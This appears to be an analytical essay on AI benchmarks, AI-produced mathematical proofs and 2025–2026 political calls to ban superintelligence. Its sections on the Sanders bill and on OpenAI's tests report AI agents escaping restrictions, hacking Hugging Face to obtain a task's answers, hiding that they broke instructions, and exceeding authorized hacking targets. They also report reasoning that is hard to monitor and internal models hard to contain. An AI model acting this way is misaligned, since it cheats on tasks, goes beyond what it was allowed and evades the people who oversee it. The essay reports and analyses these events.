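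In 2024, DeepMind's systems had earned a silver-medal score of 28, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. The 2025 models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limits. The contest's markers graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's answers. DeepMind's score is therefore slightly stronger evidence, although OpenAI published its model's proofs for anyone to check.

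This was a better comparison with people than GPT-4's bar exam, because the problems were new, so their solutions could not have been in the training data, and the human baseline came from known people with official scores. The main doubt is what counts as one attempt. DeepMind's model explored many possible solutions at once, and its instructions included general hints for olympiad problems. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that students would also do better if they could, for example, work as a team and submit only their best solution. When the research project MathArena gave the same problems to publicly available models, the best one scored 13 points, too few for a bronze medal.

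### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts. One question asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. Riemer and Peter (2026) explain in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* that the exam's makers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly.

When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. A year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 38.3%. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra* reported 57.2% for OpenAI's new model and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both models could use software tools, so part of the rise may come from easier conditions.

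The low scores of early 2025 did not show how far models were behind people, because the exam's makers had removed questions that the first models answered correctly. Suppose that a model and a professor each know the answers to half of 1,000 questions, and that what one knows is unrelated to what the other knows. If the makers remove the 500 questions that the model got right, it scores 0% on the rest, while the professor still scores about 50%, even though the two did equally well on the full set.

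This kind of selection also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and that a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. Rejecting the questions it answered correctly leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. If many of these remain, even a perfect expert would score well below 100%.

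Riemer and Peter argued in January 2026 that rising scores only meant that models had become better at the kinds of questions in the exam. They quoted the exam's makers, who wrote that a high score alone would not show that a model could do research independently. The makers' caution was sound, but within a year models were producing new mathematics, which undercuts the claim that they had only improved at exam questions.

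### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 with several hundred unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. At first, no model solved more than 2% of them. OpenAI's o3 reached about 25% a month later, but Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to almost all the questions. Outsiders could not rule out contamination. Epoch AI apologized for not being more open.

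By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. On Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The published percentages fit a set of 41 questions, of which Astra missed one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's figure for Claude Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% after the launch. Those figures amount to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. Such small differences are weak evidence of which model is the better mathematician, and Astra has almost no room left to improve on Tier 4.

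FrontierMath's questions are closer to research than the Olympiad's, and some would take specialists days to solve. But all of them already had known answers, and a model could get credit for the right number without proving it was correct.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The software engineer François Chollet had a more basic objection to tests like these. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

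intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks mastered / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000, a test of skill would give them the same mark. But Chollet's measure would rate the first player far higher, provided neither began with more relevant knowledge.

This distinction explains why AlphaGo Zero, which needed millions of games to master Go, did not seem generally intelligent. It matters less for some safety questions, because a hacking program can do the same harm however many examples it trained on. But a system that learns quickly could become dangerous in areas where nobody had thought to test it.

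Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with colored grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Language models did badly on it for years, until o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 using a great deal of computing power. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

By late 2025, Chollet and his colleagues suspected that developers had trained models on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, cites the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 as one piece of evidence. The reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct codes for those colors in ARC puzzles, although nobody had given the model the codes or mentioned the test. A high score could thus reflect skill gained through extensive training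 on similar puzzles, which Chollet had wanted to exclude.

### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It contains 135 simple video games, 110 of them private, played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by pressing keys or clicking on squares, then win the game. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to make each one unlike existing games.

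The score depends on how many moves the player needs on first meeting the game:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If the human figure is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Chollet's formula uses moves as a measure of experience, so a model that wins by trying everything gets almost no credit. A model can think for any length of time between moves.

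To set the human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public about $130 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. Most games had about ten players, who each tried the game once. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among players who completed it. Until April 2026 it was the second-best player's number of moves, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this method let one lucky choice decide a level's baseline.

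The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. By its figures, people finished the 25 public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 players finished. The baseline for each level excludes players who got stuck on it, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

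The forum user momom2 objected that these choices guarantee a high human score and penalize any system that does slightly worse. This is a fair criticism of the headline comparison at launch, which compared 100% for people with less than 1% for AI. A player who needs 25% more moves than the baseline on every level scores only 64%. But the average tester would still have scored about 100 times as much as the best model under the same formula, so the scoring rule cannot explain most of the gap.

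### From below 1% to human parity

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Later that spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored under 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose quickly.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | With the developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
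| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | By September | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. OpenAI found in July that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but the harness dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. After OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and summarize old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

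According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it used the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair. When Astra came out on September 3, the foundation tested it with two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning. Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels, which the foundation's Greg Kamradt called effectively human parity.

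The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all the same. The second harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. Even Astra's lower score is above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester. That estimate comes from records of the public games, and the private games on which Astra scored 62.7% are harder.

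On the same setup, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, an eightfold rise in about two months. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different setups. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted.

Newer models produced the December 4 results. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the foundation is already developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

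### OpenAI's claim about AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" before the launch, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*. He was more tentative in another remark, quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, suggesting that people might look back in a few years and decide that AGI had arrived around this time, perhaps with this model.

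The foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Astra met that standard for one kind of skill, learning small puzzle games that take people a few minutes. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

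Live Science also reported a complaint from independent researchers and benchmark makers that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization instead of general intelligence. That complaint is hard to support for ARC-AGI-3 if "prompt" means the written instructions, because the foundation's published prompt for its standard harness is five short sentences telling the model to play the game and win. OpenAI says the two settings it changed do not target the benchmark, and any developer can use them.

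The complaint is stronger as an objection to how companies choose and report their results. The Next Web notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best score in the standard one, so how the model's memory was arranged mattered more than how hard it reasoned. OpenAI's table gave only the higher figure, next to a rival's score from the standard harness. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy called rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves "benchmaxxing".

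Results on other tests were also mixed. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks, while the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the model impressive but expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Human parity on ARC-AGI-3 was a milestone in learning unfamiliar games, but it was incomplete evidence for AGI under either definition.

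Whether Astra counts as AGI is also a poor guide to how it behaves. In an OpenAI test that gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while the more capable Astra never did. That result is reassuring, but OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. A puzzle-game score could not have predicted either change.

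### Problems that nobody had solved

The earlier tests all had known answers, but in 2026 AI systems began to solve open mathematical problems. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about networks. Mathematicians had also known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this bound to 240. In September, Astra helped to reduce it to 186.

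Much more famous problems followed that autumn.

| Problem | Open since | What is now proved | Who produced the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow | 1930s | A smoothly moving fluid that obeys the equations can reach infinite speed | OpenAI (September); Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge with AI (November) |
| VP versus VNP | Late 1970s | Some quantities with a simple definition take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to compute | Anthropic, then OpenAI (November) |
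| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | It is exactly 9/4 | OpenAI (October and November) |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | The number of primes below any large number stays very close to a known estimate | Alpöge with Claude (November) |

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow considered VP ≠ VNP the most important result in his field so far that year. The Riemann hypothesis is the best known of the four, and many mathematicians regarded it as the most important open problem in mathematics. After Claude's success, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned of the risks of superintelligence (Euronews, *We should not be okay with a handover of society to AI*, 2026).

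The matrix result concerns multiplying square matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Computers do this constantly, including when they run neural networks. In the school method, each number in the answer combines a row of one table with a column of the other, which takes n multiplications if the tables have n rows. The answer has n² numbers, so the total is n³ multiplications. Doubling the number of rows and columns therefore requires 8 times as many multiplications.

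In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works on larger matrices if you divide them into quarters, then divide those quarters again, and so on. Doubling a matrix's size then multiplies the work by about 7, so the work grows roughly as the size raised to the power 2.81. Over the following decades, further improvements lowered that exponent to about 2.37, which means each doubling multiplies the work by about 5.2.

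Nobody knew how low the exponent could go. The answer has n² numbers, so the exponent cannot be lower than 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, a result outside researchers have since proved independently. Doubling n now multiplies the work by about 4.76. In November, OpenAI followed with a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. This second result is a different kind of achievement because it covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

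The exponent describes how quickly the work grows as tables become extremely large. A method with a better exponent can still be slower at any size that people use if it involves enough extra steps. The theorem therefore does not mean that computers will soon run neural networks faster.

### Why the usual objections no longer apply

Solutions to open problems need no human baseline. The significance of an Olympiad result depended on whether the system was compared with school students or professors, and on how much time each had. For the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison is with everyone who had tried since 1859, none of whom had found a proof, so it doesn't depend on a choice of crowd workers or median players.

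The training data could not contain a proof that did not exist, so contamination is not a problem for open problems either. The data could contain useful ideas, but so could the libraries that mathematicians use. Overlap with earlier work raises a question of credit but does not cast doubt on the result. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its approach to the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

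The Navier–Stokes, VP ≠ VNP and matrix results all have versions that a computer can check, so nobody has to take the reasoning on trust. People only have to judge exactly what each theorem states. For example, a proof checker accepts both OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but a person has to notice that the second is a stronger result. OpenAI's proof applies to a fluid under a smooth outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge's needs no outside force.

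### How much people contributed

The claim that AI solved a problem can describe very different divisions of labor between people and AI. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they did roughly 100 years of continuous work in total. People still chose the problem and built the system, and the dispute with Buckmaster is partly about whether people also supplied the approach.

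Alpöge, a professional mathematician, worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. He may have chosen promising directions, spotted dead ends or suggested the central idea, and readers cannot tell from a finished proof who did what. The result shows what an expert and a model can do together. To measure the model's share, researchers would have to give the same problem to the model alone and to experts without it.

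This matters for arguments about control because people could still limit systems that needed expert direction at every turn by withholding that direction. When thousands of agents settle a famous problem in under four days, people have much less time to follow the work, let alone redirect it. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore more relevant to Norbert Wiener's worry about speed than the Riemann proof, although the Riemann hypothesis is more famous.

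### What the theorems do not show

The list of theorems contains only successes. If a company tried 500 famous problems and solved four, the public would mostly hear about the four. The proofs show that AI can solve some problems that no person had solved, but they don't show how often it succeeds or how it would do on a problem chosen by someone outside the company.

Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models can automate work in an area if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on whether their answers are correct. Mathematics meets both conditions, while most other work lacks such feedback. Ten thousand agents can try millions of steps, discard those that a checker rejects and build on the rest, using only computing power.

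The foundation wrote this in March and also said then that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were far off. That judgment now looks doubtful for mathematics, but the point about feedback has held up better. Even in AI research, models reduced measurable faults in other models but chose between research proposals barely better than chance. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may therefore still be bad at judging which experiments are worth running.

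These proofs do not establish whether the same systems could run a company, persuade voters or escape from a laboratory, because nobody tested those abilities. Some dangerous work, such as hacking, gives feedback as exact as mathematics does, and Astra had already found unknown flaws in well-protected software.

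## Calls to limit superhuman AI, 2025–2026

In September 2026, a member of Congress co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence. Its drafters had based their case on AI agents that escaped their developers' control, not on test scores. In November, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's AI chief warned that people might lose control of AI, and within hours the congresswoman was using the warning to call for a ban. Her support for a ban therefore predated the milestone.

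### The October 2025 statement

The campaign for a ban began well before the famous theorems. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letters of 2015 and 2023, published a one-sentence statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable.

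AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, and the AI Safety Newsletter later put the total above 50,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

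The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The new statement has no time limit, but it would let companies keep building stronger models short of superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who signed both, said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Its conditions of scientific agreement and public support could be met in principle, but it gives no way to measure either, so the prohibition could last indefinitely.

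The definition of superintelligence is also loose. The explanation published with the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, requires only "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat the best person at 60 out of 100 such tasks would be superintelligent by the second definition but not by the first. Both definitions require a system to outperform all humans, but neither lists the tasks, so a regulator could not tell from a benchmark when a company had built a superintelligent system.

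Both texts cite the companies' stated goal of building superintelligence and experts' belief that it is less than ten years away. Hardin adds that those experts say nobody knows how to control it. Neither text mentions a test result, although AI systems had matched gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad three months earlier.

In a poll of Americans that the institute also published, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized the results by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because the 95% could include people who were unsure or would accept a race with some rules. The 64% figure is a better measure of support for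 the statement.

### The Riemann proof and Wang's warning

Levent Alpöge released his claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts.

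Volunteers checked the proof's code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified on Saturday that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check at the University of Waterloo, and all 175,187 files passed. On Monday, Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026) still described the proof as unchecked.

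Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, posted his essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on Sunday. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. An AI system has helped to achieve what Wang called "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment".
2. Models will therefore be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. The remaining obstacles are specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experiments.
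3. Automated research could move too fast for people to understand or monitor.
4. People would be unlikely to keep control of AI that improved itself without constraint.

Besides the proof, Wang cited two years of progress in coding, hacking and AI agents as evidence, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

The second step is the weakest, because a computer can check a proof but not most AI research, and in the *TASTE* study models had done poorly at choosing between research proposals. Experiments may also be a larger obstacle than Wang suggests, since a more capable designer would still have to wait a month for the results of a month-long training run.

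The fourth step is almost true by definition, because a process that nobody constrains is not under anyone's control. The practical question is whether people can constrain it. I. J. Good raised the same problem in 1965 with his idea of an intelligence explosion, and the Riemann proof is relevant to it only because it makes automated research seem closer.

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang described the proof as the work of people helped by "an alien mind that we don't understand". But the proof is a poor example of work that people cannot supervise, because they established in about a day that it was correct, although they did not yet understand it. A guide described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove.

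Wang also wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. If so, the easier problem was by far the more dangerous one, which is a good reason not to judge a system's danger by the difficulty of the problems it solves.

### How people responded to Wang

The post had more than 8 million views in half a day. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona shared it within hours, writing that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The same day, Senator Cory Booker urged lawmakers to restrain "the race to recursive self-improvement". Jon Favreau, Obama's former chief speechwriter, wanted elected officials to stop AI companies from handing control to machines, and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings it would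 take.

These replies are weak evidence that the proof changed anyone's mind. Ansari was an original co-sponsor of the September bill, so Wang gave her a new argument for a position she already held. In his reply, Booker did not commit to any particular law. Kelly listed Wang's warning alongside earlier ones from Anthropic, Elon Musk and a former head of alignment at OpenAI.

They were also responding more to Wang than to the theorem. Few politicians can judge a result about prime numbers, but anyone can see why it matters that a senior AI executive thinks people may lose control. The proof may have affected politics mainly by alarming someone politicians would listen to.

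Wang criticized the "lazy thinking" that superintelligence is inevitable and the only remaining problem is making it safe, but he did not ask for a halt. After people reacted to his post, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse models for months over safety concerns.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their AI systems escaped human control and hacked into other companies. It does not mention that Astra matched human performance on ARC-AGI-3.

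It gives the most space to an incident at OpenAI, in which more than 1,000 of the company's agents found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and cooperated to get around their restrictions. One message read "We've found other agents!" OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) identifies this as the Hugging Face break-in and says the agents were seeking the answers to a task they had been given. They told one another that they were breaking their instructions, and tried to hide it.

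The agents were cheating on a test, and what they did to raise their score became a leading argument for a ban, though the score itself would have been of little use to Congress. An incident like this is better evidence about control than a benchmark result, because it shows what systems did outside the test. Whether it supports a permanent ban on superintelligence is less clear, since the agents were not superintelligent and better isolation might have stopped them.

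The announcement also mentions that people had used AI to create new viruses. It quotes promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and says that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep them. That criticism is unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training after the break-in.

According to its summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The summary does not specify which humans are the baseline. Models already on sale would probably qualify if the baseline is an average adult, but perhaps none would if it is the best expert in each field. The choice of baseline, which is often a few crowd workers or a handful of doctors, would have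 serious legal consequences because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

A second definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". This definition doesn't require a human baseline, but nobody can safely test for this capability directly.

The bill's temporary pause avoids both problems because it is based on the amount of computation used. Faisal reports that the bill would bar developers from training, fine-tuning or releasing any model that took 10^25 or more operations to build until a new federal AI department had written safety rules. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would reach that total in about a month. The rule would be much easier to enforce than a ban based on human performance, but it would stop work on many models that nobody considers superintelligent.

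Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. He said he was speaking for himself and that the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe". Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. By late November, it had not cleared a committee.

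The AI Kill Switch Act, by a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems in an emergency. This proposal is narrower and follows more directly from the incidents.

### Warnings from inside the companies

Many calls for limits quote the people who build AI. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centers. *Section by Section* (2026) summarizes the bill's findings, which include Musk's statement that AI and robots will replace all jobs. The findings also include a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar workers within five years.

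On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits wanted the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws on unfair business practices, and cited company leaders' own warnings. Such warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a possible danger, but weaker evidence of its size, because executives can be wrong or have other reasons for talking about it.

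O'Sullivan (2025) suggests one such reason in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Warnings can also serve as advertising, but this does not explain why employees would support a ban on their own companies' main project, and Wang explicitly denied that superintelligence was inevitable.

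According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a more moderate statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories ranged from junior staff to chief scientists, so the statement is hard to dismiss as the view of a few dissenters.

In another report, on November 24, Axios said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff reportedly thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. If the report is accurate, it is more relevant than any public milestone because it concerns how the most powerful systems behave, although outsiders cannot examine the tests.

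### What the British and American governments did

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said he feared a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

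On September 14, six days after OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax." Yet on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters later reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

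The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including systems far below any human baseline, so the accord's name does not mean that the government thinks AI has surpassed people. It is unclear what changed in those two weeks. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill during that time, and Cappelletti reported that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were all calling for more oversight.

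### The evidence behind each call

The accord is a list of commitments and not an argument for limits, so the table leaves it out.

| Date | Call or warning | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Companies' goals, expert forecasts, lack of a method of control |
| March 2026 | Data center moratorium bill | Company leaders' warnings, including about jobs |
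| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Agents that escaped control, AI-made viruses, companies' promises |
| November 12 | Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | Company leaders' warnings |
| November 22 | Wang's essay | The Riemann proof, progress in coding, hacking and agents |
| November 24 | Staff concerns reported by Axios | Internal tests of unreleased models |
| November 30 | Burnham's call | The prospect of AI improving itself |

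Wang's essay is the clearest case of a milestone leading to a warning. The others rely more on incidents, internal findings or the opinions of people in the industry. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) similarly urged governments to act before "another warning shot".

The reasons people give for limiting AI are not always the ones that persuaded them, though. Campaigners choose evidence they expect to persuade others, and a hacked company is easier to explain than a puzzle benchmark. Milestones can also influence these calls indirectly, since an executive may issue a warning after seeing test results and a lawsuit may then quote the executive. The incidents also depended on ability, because breaking into Hugging Face required agents that were skilled at hacking.

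The Riemann proof cannot have prompted the September bill or the lawsuit, because both came before it. It could have influenced Burnham, who spoke ten days after it, but so could the Axios report or many other things.

Polls that repeat a question are more useful than one-off polls. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. GPT-4 came out during the rise, but so did the pause letter and the statement on extinction, and millions of people used a chatbot for the first time. Models improved greatly over the next two years while concern stayed level. This suggests that better scores alone do little to change public opinion, although Pew's question was not about superintelligence.

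### Is ability on tests the same as power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticized the use of GPT-4's exam scores, made a broader case against such bans in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, or its ability to change the world. A model that can plan a company's strategy has no power over the company unless someone gives it access to accounts, staff and contracts. People can withhold that access, monitor how a system uses it and take it away. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, which would leave time to correct problems.

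When the 2025 statement appeared, there was good evidence of a gap between test scores and useful work. *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* reports that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance jobs, despite high scores on other benchmarks. That figure is more than a year old, and agents have since become much more capable.

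The Hugging Face break-in is harder to fit into their account. The agents used their abilities to get access to the internet and to another company's systems, which nobody had given them. Slow adoption doesn't protect against this either, because a hacker does not need the victim to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of ordinary security, which OpenAI could fix with stronger isolation and monitoring. Their distinction still holds for a system that only proves theorems, but a system that is good at hacking can use that capability to gain power.

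### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In an essay in August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected to the pessimism of other AI developers. Giella quotes him saying that he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". He thought it dangerous to let a few organizations control the technology for the sake of safety, and proposed "delivering superintelligence to everyone" so that no single group would have too much power.

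The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, since a strict licensing system could leave a few companies and one government agency in charge of the world's most powerful technology. But giving everyone access addresses the danger that some people will use AI to dominate others, and does little about systems that nobody can control. A balance of power also fails when attack is much easier than defense. If one person in a million used a model to make a dangerous virus, it could still spread even if everyone else meant well.

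Zuckerberg accepts some limits. According to Wang, he has asked all AI companies, including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers instead of making AI that improves itself. This would slow AI self-improvement, the process Wang fears most, but it depends on competitors doing the same. Faisal reports that Zuckerberg has rejected calls from Amodei and Altman for a coordinated slowdown.

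### The race with China

The Trump administration objects mainly that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. In early November, Trump told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

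The Sanders bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but its pause would begin before any other country had agreed to one. This is a serious objection to the pause, because if Chinese developers are only months behind, a one-year American pause could put them ahead, and they might be no more careful.

The objection is much weaker against a joint slowdown. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and that Amodei favored trying to slow down on similar terms. The objection also has little force against rules that would barely delay anyone, such as requiring companies to report break-ins by their own AI agents.

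## Forecasts of when machines would pass humans, and their record

Many calls to limit AI rely on forecasts. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, for example, cited experts who expected it in less than ten years. Nobody can check such a forecast yet. But since 2016, AI researchers have predicted when machines would pass people at dozens of narrower tasks, and many of those dates have now come.

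### Three surveys of AI researchers

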